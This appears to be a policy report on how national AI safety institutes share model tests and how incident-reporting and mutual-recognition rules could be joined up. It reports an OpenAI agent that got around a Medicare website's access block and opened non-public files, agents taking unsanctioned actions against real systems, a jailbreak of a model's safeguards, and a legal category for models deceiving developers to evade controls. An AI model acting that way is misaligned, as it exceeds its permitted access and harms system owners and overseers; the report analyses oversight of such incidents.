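Chance also affects the score. In the hacking tests, each agent tried every puzzle ten times. In one set of 79 puzzles, one agent solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other agent had mixed results on 39. Two institutes that tried each puzzle only once could easily get different scores with identical settings. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which gives evaluators a rough idea of how many attempts to run.

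In the languages exercise, the AI grader and the human graders also disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. For example, one user asked about DNA testing a lock of another person's hair. The AI grader accepted the answer because it included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

National law can make a test question invalid. Canadian graders found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe an offence in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. A model that helped the user would have failed the test as written, even though it would not have helped anyone break Canadian law.

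### What the six institutes can do

The institutes' budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget, and Australia committed A$29.9 million in late 2025. These sums also do not show how many skilled evaluators each institute has now. Each institute's role in the exercises and its access to new models are more informative.

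| Institute | Part in the joint exercises | Access to models before release |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Co-led the pilot and led the hacking tests | Regular, through voluntary agreements, but less certain since September 2026 |
| United States | Co-led the pilot; absent from the agents exercise | Strongest of the six; the government asks developers to let it test new models first |
| Japan | Ran separate tests in Japanese and graded answers | Has an agreement with Anthropic; no published test before release is known |
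| Canada | Translated, graded and analysed; no documented test runs | None known |
| Singapore | Co-led the pilot; led the languages exercise and the fraud and leak tests | None known |
| Australia | Ran tests in the languages and agents exercises | Anthropic has agreed to joint evaluations; no published test before release is known |

None of the six appears to have a legal right to test every frontier model before release. President Trump's June order asks American developers to let government agencies test their most powerful models for cyber risks up to 30 days before release, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Developers can refuse, and the British institute also depends on voluntary agreements. The EU has the clearest legal powers in the network because the Commission can have models evaluated under the AI Act.

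Voluntary access can be withheld, as Britain found in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their next models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

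The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that by October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

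Australia took part in the joint exercises before it had its own institute, drawing on researchers from the national science agency, a university and three smaller organisations. The government announced the institute in late 2025. AAP reported that it had begun testing AI models in 2026 under its general manager, Kate Conroy. Shepparton News also reported that she was appointed in May. The UK's AI Security Institute says the two institutes agreed that month to work together on test methods and share research findings. The Australian institute also advises the country's regulators and works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to the department's *AI safety science*.

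One of those developers, Anthropic, promised to share findings on new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government*. In June, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, welcomed access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave that access for cyber defence about two months after announcing the model. The institute does not appear to have published results from its own tests by early December, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much it adds to Australia's earlier work.

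### How much the countries share

Members share methods more readily than anything else. In July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guide advises evaluators to grade answers the same way when comparing models, but lets them vary the instructions to see a model's best performance. It also advises them to record every change and check automated grades against a sample of human judgements. A British or Japanese evaluator who followed this advice would at least know why another institute got a different score.

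The guide covers only automated question-and-answer tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. Governments that fear cyber attacks, weapons or loss of control need these omitted tests most. The guide also doesn't explain how to interpret a result, so two governments could agree on a score and still disagree about releasing the model. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

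Countries share test results only in part. The three joint reports are public, but the later two do not reveal which model received which score. Scores without model names are adequate for improving test methods but of little use to a hospital choosing a model. The repository promised in Paris could make more results public, and pairs of institutes can exchange unpublished findings if their agreements allow it.

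Access to an unreleased model is the rarest form of sharing. In 2024 the American and British institutes each tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The two teams ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Claude model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute could therefore investigate for itself and still benefit from the other's work. No known arrangement gives all ten members of the network the same access.

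### Could one country rely on another's test?

For some dangers, countries could probably rely on each other's tests. If British evaluators show that a model can break into widely used server software, Japan has little need to repeat the whole test, because many Japanese companies run the same software. Japanese officials would still want to see how much help the model had and whether it succeeded more than once.

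A British finding that a model refuses dangerous requests in English would be less useful to Japan, because the same safeguards can fail in Japanese. In the agents exercise, the AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute was there to check the verdicts in Telugu and Hindi.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. The British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but a jailbreak apparently prompted the US restrictions in June. The jailbreak does not mean the British evaluators did poor work, since a test can show only which attacks failed when they tried them. A government relying on a foreign test would therefore need updates on later discoveries as well as the original report.

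It would also need the details behind the score. The pilot teams found the mistake in the mathematics test because they could read one another's code and logs. If Singapore had sent only its first score of 89.9%, the others might have concluded the model was worse at mathematics than it was. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a similar mistake could make a model look safer than it is.

Some countries may never gain the skills to make these checks, because their partners run the tests for them. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agents exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading system. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this role, perhaps to use their limited time on languages that nobody else could cover.

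Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would cost more and could produce less consistent results. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* found that running tests on common software made joint work more efficient. As a compromise, one institute could run the full test while others repeat a sample, much as Australia and Japan did with the Mandarin and Japanese prompts. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests joint funding, which could help members with fewer resources take part in this way.

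### Commercial secrecy and national security

Developers have good reason to limit who sees an unreleased model. Test results could reveal to competitors what it can do, and someone could steal the weights if ten institutes held copies. But evaluators can run most tests without a copy, by sending questions to the model on the developer's servers. The developer can record the questions and end the evaluators' access afterwards. The network has also shown that institutes can publish lessons about testing without naming the model behind each score.

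Adan and colleagues point out that evaluators who see only a model's answers cannot carry out many rigorous safety checks, some of which require access to its internal workings. Developers could let all members query a model and reserve closer inspection for a few institutes with secure facilities. The other members would then have to trust those institutes on the hardest questions.

Governments' security concerns are harder to address. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and questions about biological weapons can reveal dangerous information even without the answers. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive questions and successful jailbreaks. Keeping questions private also prevents developers from training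 models on them, which would make later scores misleadingly high.

Selective disclosure works well for public reports, but a government deciding whether to protect its banks may need the information that evaluators left out. Britain and Canada plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Australia is also a member, but Singapore and Japan are not and would need separate arrangements.

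The White House has its own reasons to want American evaluators to test models first. The US government can stop an American company from releasing a model, so it needs to know about serious dangers before anyone else has to respond. It may also want to keep a foreign government from learning how to use a new capability before American agencies understand it.

But a second team can find what the first one missed. In the pilot's reading test, the American team scored more than nine points higher than the British team with the same model by prompting it differently. In a test for dangerous abilities, a gap like that could determine whether evaluators recognise a threat. The United States could let trusted institutes test at the same time as its own agencies, as it did with Britain in 2024, or reserve the last part of the 30 days for them. If American agencies use the whole period themselves,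 their allies will have to test the model when criminals can already use it.

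## Whether national rules are close enough to join up

A government that cannot test a frontier model before release has to rely on the developer's legal duties, which usually come from another country's law. Of the jurisdictions in the table, only the EU and California had binding safety duties for frontier developers in force in early December 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use the number of operations (calculations) in a model's training to decide which models need the most scrutiny.

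| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Duties before release | Incident reports | Outside audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, with stricter duties for those posing systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | For the stricter group: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect it from theft | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
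| United States (federal) | The most capable models, if developers agree | Voluntary government testing for up to a month | No known deadline | Promised in the September accord | None |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
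| New York (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in California | Report on each new model; safety framework from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Japan | AI in general | None binding | No deadline for developers | Not required | None |
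| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | Voluntary testing agreements | No deadline for developers | Not required | None |
| Canada | Advanced generative AI, under a voluntary code | Voluntary risk assessment and testing | No deadline for developers | Voluntary | None |
| Singapore | Generative AI, under a voluntary framework | Voluntary testing | No deadline for developers | Voluntary | None |
| Australia | AI in general, under voluntary guidance | Voluntary testing | No deadline for developers; the government is considering one | Not required | None |

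### Where the rules agree and where they conflict

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three American state laws "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else. The laws also apply to foreign companies, since any developer whose models people can use in one of the three states has to comply, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

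The EU's rules deal with much the same dangers. A developer can usually comply with both the EU's rules and those of the three states by following the strictest rule on each point, such as the shortest deadline. Most of the differences therefore give companies extra work and expense but don't force them to break one law to obey another.

The EU covers more models because its threshold is a tenth of the American one, which is 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed the American threshold, but analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Penalties differ even more. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

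The definition of a reportable incident is the hardest difference to bridge. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
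- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A model could break into a hospital's network and leave without meeting any of these descriptions. The EU's definition also includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Neither regime requires developers to report near misses or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to qualify, according to Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

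National security could bring these rules into conflict. The Illinois law lets developers remove details from published documents to protect US national security. If the US government told a company to keep a test result from foreigners and the European Commission demanded that result under the AI Act, the company could not obey both. The White House has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies have tested them.

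### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord cannot be enforced in court. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight.

The accord could still matter to other countries if the auditors' findings become public, because their regulators could then use them. But a regulator in Canada or Japan would need to know what the auditors checked, and by what criteria, to decide whether an American review is as good as its own, and the administration has been reluctant to disclose such details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained on 9 September that the testing framework behind Trump's June order was confidential and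 asked him to publish it.

### Why Australia and Singapore have no frontier AI law

Like many other jurisdictions, Australia and Singapore have influence over how people use AI but no frontier developer of their own. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Most of the duties that did exist fell on businesses that use AI, because regulators already had authority over those businesses.

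In 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws and the new AI Safety Institute. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it to pause the guardrails and look for gaps in existing law first. The commission feared that new rules would hold back a technology that could greatly benefit Australia. The government also wanted to attract data centres. Relying on existing law works reasonably well when an Australian bank misuses AI, because a regulator can investigate the bank, but less well when the problem begins at an AI lab in California.

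Singapore has preferred voluntary frameworks and public testing tools since before frontier models became a diplomatic subject. Its market is small, so a developer facing an unusual local rule might delay its products there. Much of the country's income also comes from being a regional base for foreign companies, which want to use the same compliance work in several markets. In 2023 Singapore and the American standards agency NIST published a comparison of Singapore's AI testing framework with NIST's own framework. This fits a strategy of making Singapore's tests useful in other countries before requiring companies to use them.

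Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website. In Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), experts said the breach might lead Australia to toughen those laws. They also expected this to strain relations with the United States, which Australia's ban on social media for teenagers had already tested.

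### What happened at Medicare

The agent entered the website early on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time (still 18 June in the United States). OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of a public model. When the site blocked access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files.

Emails and text messages that the government released in November show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence:

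- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody notices the email that day.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email about 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the site offline.
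- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later. In Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

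### Who had a duty to tell whom

OpenAI does not appear to have had a legal duty to tell Australia about the break-in. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a breach of personal information it holds if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI was the intruder and did not hold Medicare's information, and nobody has found that the agent reached personal data. The government is considering whether the break-in was illegal, but a law against breaking into a computer system does not require the intruder to report it.

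Services Australia had known for years that it relied on outsiders to tell it about data breaches. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that, according to the agency's data breach plans, it had no legal authority to make third parties share information about breaches involving the credentials it issued. The federal auditor had recommended arrangements for faster notice. Those arrangements concerned stolen Medicare numbers, so they might not have covered a break-in by an AI agent, but the weakness was similar.

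In the United States, where OpenAI is based, California's law was the most obvious candidate for requiring a report. It gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But it defines such incidents narrowly. Jonathan Snow, an official in that office, told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's much larger attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Medicare breach almost certainly did not meet it either.

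It is also doubtful that EU law imposed a duty, because the website was in Australia and the agent was internal. The White House accord did not yet exist. The ministerial briefing of 18 September described the breach as low impact and without regulatory implications, and it was probably right about the regulatory implications under the law at the time.

Even a breach that met California's definition would have been reported to California officials, not to the Australian government. Legislators also gave little thought to other countries when they wrote the Illinois law, which was inspired by California's. It allows state officials to share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not list foreign governments.

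### What a shared reporting rule would have changed

Suppose the G7, Australia and Singapore had all required developers to report any unauthorised entry by an AI system, whether or not it caused harm, within 72 hours, the deadline Illinois and New York chose. OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. California's 15-day deadline would have brought the notification forward by only two weeks.

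For about four weeks, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government website that the website's owner did not know about, and a criminal could have found it too. With the earlier notice, Services Australia would have taken the site offline around 20 August if it had responded as quickly as it did in September.

A rule that each country name one office to receive reports at any hour could also have reduced the delay inside the Australian government. That office would pass reports to the affected agency, the cyber authorities and the testing institute, so OpenAI would not have had to guess which address to use. France's proposed G7 high-level group might have kept the list of contacts, but Australia would have needed a separate arrangement to be on it.

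A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed. Governments would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, at least when the agents can reach the internet. The rules would have to cover governments as well as companies, because the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its own tests, according to Schwab and colleagues.

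Australia could obtain much of this through a national law that covered foreign developers. Other countries would benefit most from sharing. If Australia passed a summary to Singapore and Canada, they could check whether the same company's agents had visited their own health websites. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations around the world, so the Medicare breach was far from the only one. The companies and governments that signed the Paris Call recognised the value of such alerts but did not promise to send them.

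A low reporting threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Requiring two kinds of notice could prevent this. A developer would immediately send the affected organisation a short notice, whatever the harm, and would send regulators a full report only if the incident was serious or resembled others. Illinois already lets companies correct an initial report later, so they have less excuse to wait until every fact is known.

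Governments would also have to agree on when to tell the public. On 18 September, the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. A short delay can protect a website while engineers repair it, but it can also be used to protect a minister from embarrassment. California keeps individual reports confidential. Its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell how well its system works.

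A legal deadline doesn't guarantee prompt reporting either. According to iTnews, Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025, 71% of them at least 50 days after learning of the breach. Australia's current plans concern reporting by AI developers, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a mandatory scheme. Public agencies might also need some pressure to report promptly.

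### How mutual recognition would work

Mutual recognition would let one country accept another's tests or approvals of an AI model in place of its own, so governments could share the work of checking models before problems occur. Singapore and Finland agreed in 2021 to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for smart household devices. A manufacturer with one country's label can get the other's without repeating all the tests.

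For a frontier model, an arrangement between Canada and Australia might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on what evaluators should test, such as a model's ability to break into networks, and on how to run the test.
2. An accreditation body in each country checks that the local laboratories are competent and independent. Accreditation bodies abroad check its work in turn.
3. A Canadian laboratory tests the model, and the Australian regulator accepts the result without repeating the test.
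4. Australia keeps the right to suspend recognition if the laboratory proves unreliable or the developer changes the model.

International networks of accreditation bodies already support this sort of trade in other products, but governments would have to extend them to AI, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out. The supply of qualified testers is also at an early stage. California's SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent verification organisations by 2028, and a companion bill would have AI auditors register by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). SB 813 does not require developers to use these organisations. Connecticut has launched a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations.

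Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal rule or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, provided it is about as strict on incident reports, risk assessment and outside audits. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, Illinois can punish it as though it had broken the state's. This is an attractive model for countries, because one that accepts another's rules can still enforce them. However, the Illinois law currently recognises only federal standards and would have to be amended to accept an Australian or European equivalent.

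### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more ambitious arrangement, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. The organization would set minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies.

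Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The United States can ban a country's airlines from American airports if that country's oversight falls short. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements at least match the international minimum.

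For AI, the pressure would come from trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation might make these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this rule, all certified countries would have to impose the restrictions automatically or risk losing their own certificates.

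The design has two advantages for a group as varied as the G7 and its guests. A country with frontier developers would not have to open them to foreign inspectors, because the international body would examine its regulator instead. A smaller country such as Singapore or Kenya could ask that body to monitor companies on its behalf, and so take part without first building a large regulator. The country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

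But the plan assumed that countries with advanced AI would soon have licensing systems. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing AI companies, large data centres and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold that the American states later chose. The United States has no federal licence for any of these. If certification required such licences, it would fail, and so would Japan, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Australia.

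The threat to close markets is also weaker here than in aviation. A small airline that can't land in New York loses more than New York does. But Australia's banks and hospitals depend on American models, so an import ban would hurt Australia long before it led the United States to change its laws. The paper warns that if a major market left, others might follow, and that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. It would accept a small founding group that expanded later. That group could include the EU and a few countries prepared to legislate, but without the United States it would have to begin with a milder measure than an import ban.

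### Can recognition begin without similar laws?

Critics of mutual recognition usually object that the countries need comparable laws first. When Australia recognises a foreign approval of a medicine, it knows a regulator has judged the medicine safe enough to sell. No such approval exists for an American frontier model. If the EU accepted a voluntary American review in place of its own legal requirements, European companies would ask why they had to meet a stricter standard. Developers might also seek approval wherever the rules were weakest.

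This is a good argument against recognising approvals now. It is weaker against recognising tests, because Australia could accept a British finding about what a model can do and still decide for itself whether a hospital may use the model.

Sharing incident reports is another practical first step, because a country can use a warning without approving of the law that produced it. But this needs more legal support than its advocates sometimes suggest. Governments have to require developers to report, and officials need permission to send confidential reports abroad. Illinois would have to add trusted foreign authorities to its list of recipients, and Australia would have to pass its reporting law. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps like these at home before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

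Australia therefore has a good opportunity to try this in the bills it is preparing for 2027. Its government could use the same 72-hour deadline as New York and Illinois, count unauthorised entry as an incident even when nobody is hurt, and allow its officials to share reports with Singapore and the G7 members. Developers would have little reason to object to the deadline, since both states will already be holding them to it. The wider definition of an incident would be harder to win agreement on, because companies would have to disclose many more of their mistakes.

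## Whether rules set by a few countries spread to others

Even if Australia passes a good law on AI incidents, no other government has to copy it. Small groups of states have written some rules that almost every country adopted, and other texts that many countries endorsed but few acted on. Three bodies that grew out of the G7 had very different results, for reasons that matter for frontier AI.

### How a club works

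A club of states sets rules among its members and reserves some benefit for them. A government that considers only its own interest will join when

B + P > C

where B is the value of the benefits that only members get, P is the cost of any penalty that members impose on outsiders, and C is the cost of obeying the rules, less whatever the country gains from its own obedience.

The formula leaves out the safety a country gains when others comply, because the country gets that benefit whether or not it joins. If a club's rules stopped terrorists from using AI to start an epidemic, people in countries that ignored the rules would be protected too. Their governments could therefore leave the expense of following the rules to others, which economists call free-riding.

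Nordhaus modelled this problem for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Without penalties on outsiders, coalitions were stable only if their members hardly cut emissions, but small trade penalties could keep a large coalition together. This result might not hold in practice if a powerful outsider retaliated with its own tariffs.

The size of the club also affects whether its rules spread. A country can ignore being shut out of one market more easily than being shut out of ten, so each new member increases the pressure on outsiders to join. A club that starts too small may never grow large enough for outsiders to feel that pressure.

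### Money laundering and the power of a list

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. Drug traffickers were moving their profits through banks in countries that had no laws against it. The G7 and the European Commission brought in eight more countries, including Australia, Switzerland and Luxembourg. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019) says the eight added expertise and the views of countries with particular experience of the problem. Switzerland and Luxembourg also held a lot of foreign money, so excluding them would have left an obvious gap in the rules.

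The 16 founders agreed on 40 Recommendations within a year. These were specific enough to check. A country has to make money laundering a crime, for example, and its banks have to know who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In 1991 FATF began to monitor whether its members were doing this. The system now works roughly as follows:

1. Officials from other countries review a country's laws and judge whether they work in practice.
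2. If FATF finds serious weaknesses and the country agrees to a plan with deadlines, it goes on a public "grey list".
3. When the country has finished the plan, reviewers visit to confirm that the changes are real and will last. FATF then removes it from the list.
4. FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and calls on all countries to apply extra checks or, for the most dangerous, countermeasures. In October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

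FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024 and decided in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed its plan. FATF removed it from the list on 30 October, after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). By then the government had strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and increased prosecutions.

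FATF cannot fine anyone, and most of the pressure comes from banks. Foreign banks may examine payments from a grey-listed country more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that the listing does not itself oblige American banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected to the country. Their legal duties come from American law, and they use the list to help judge risk.

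Studies suggest this pressure has real effects. International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Investors may have had other reasons to leave some of these countries, so the exact figure is uncertain. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries.

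FATF's rules spread far beyond its founders. It has 40 members, and nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions. China joined and held the presidency in 2019–20. Australia was a founder and has held the presidency twice. Singapore joined in 1992 and held the presidency until mid-2024, as Financial Institutions News (2024) reported. As a large financial centre, Singapore had good reason to join, because its banks depend on the trust of banks elsewhere.

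Adopting rules is easier than making them work. In October, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said reviewers had found low effectiveness in 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these governments have passed the laws but don't have enough investigators or prosecutors to use them.

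The main reason to think the system unfair is that poor countries can lose investment for failing to meet standards they had no part in originally writing, although most of the world's laundered money passes through richer places. FATF has listed some of its own members, including Türkiye, which left the grey list in 2024. But it has never listed the United States, even though its 2016 review gave the country the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. In October FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, which may reduce the burden on them but won't give them seats at FATF.

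### Missiles and a rule without a referee

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is an informal understanding between governments, who agree on a list of equipment and technology and control its export through their own licences. Under the strictest guideline, members are expected to refuse nearly all exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km.

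The Missile Technology Control Regime has 35 members. Australia joined in 1990, and its foreign ministry, DFAT, describes membership as a political commitment. Singapore is not a member, and neither it nor the regime appears to have explained why. Singapore's own export law still covers missile technology, so it has taken on much of the burden of membership without a vote on the list of controlled items.

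MTCR members gain less from membership than FATF members do. Joining does not entitle a country to anyone's missile technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) names international legitimacy as the main attraction, and suggests that India joined in 2016 partly to make its existing long-range missiles more acceptable. Legitimacy has some value to a rising power, but it would not persuade a government that badly wants to buy or sell missiles.

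The regime has no inspectors or penalties, and each government interprets the guidelines for itself. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat certain large, slow drones as part of the less restricted category, partly so that American companies could sell more of them. The other members could object but could not stop it.

Israel follows the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime without being a member. China pledged in November 2000 not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, published a list of controlled items in 2002, and applied to join in 2004. Members rejected the application because they believed Chinese entities were still supplying missile technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The refusal protected the regime's credibility, but it left a major supplier with no say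 in the rules and less to lose by breaking them.

### An AI club with nothing to withhold

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a proposal by Canada and France for an expert panel like the UN's climate panel. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the other G7 members supported the idea except the United States, which joined in 2020, partly to shape the partnership and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. Australia and Singapore were among the 15 founding members.

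GPAI's experts worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Brookings found a "dearth of useful outputs" and gives three reasons:

- **Control:** Centres in Montreal and Paris organised the substantive work, so other members felt that it belonged to Canada and France.
- **Money:** Contributions were small or voluntary, and staff came and went. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.
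- **Purpose:** Many experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that and that GPAI should produce practical tools.

Meanwhile the OECD, which hosted GPAI's secretariat, was producing work that governments used, such as a definition of AI and a way to classify AI systems. Talks on renewing the hosting agreement failed in 2023. GPAI (2024) records that a working group then offered members a choice between moving the secretariat and merging with the OECD's AI work. Ministers announced the merger in July 2024. The merger gave Singapore, which is not an OECD member, an equal say in this part of the OECD's work.

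GPAI has grown to 46 countries and the EU, and its entry terms are clearer than those of any G7 meeting. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, an applicant must commit to the OECD's AI principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it.

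Few rules spread as GPAI's membership grew, because GPAI had none that were hard to follow. Its reports were public, so outsiders could use them without joining. The AI principles did spread quickly, from early G7 discussions to 44 countries at the OECD in 2019 and then to the G20. Governments could endorse them without changing much. Their spread helps countries agree on vocabulary, but it gives little reason to expect that a more demanding rule, such as delaying the release of a model, would spread the same way.

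### What a frontier AI club would need

FATF had three advantages that the other two bodies wholly or partly lacked. Banks could create difficulties for a country that ignored its rules, reviewers could check whether a country was complying, and a listed country knew exactly what to do to get off the list. The missile regime has important rules but no way to check compliance. GPAI has an open path to membership, but it has nothing for reviewers to check and little that members can withhold.

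Frontier AI does not yet have rules like the Financial Action Task Force's 40 Recommendations. The Hiroshima code is too loose for reviewers to judge whether a government has complied with it. Reviewers could check narrower duties, such as whether a country requires incident reports and passes warnings on.

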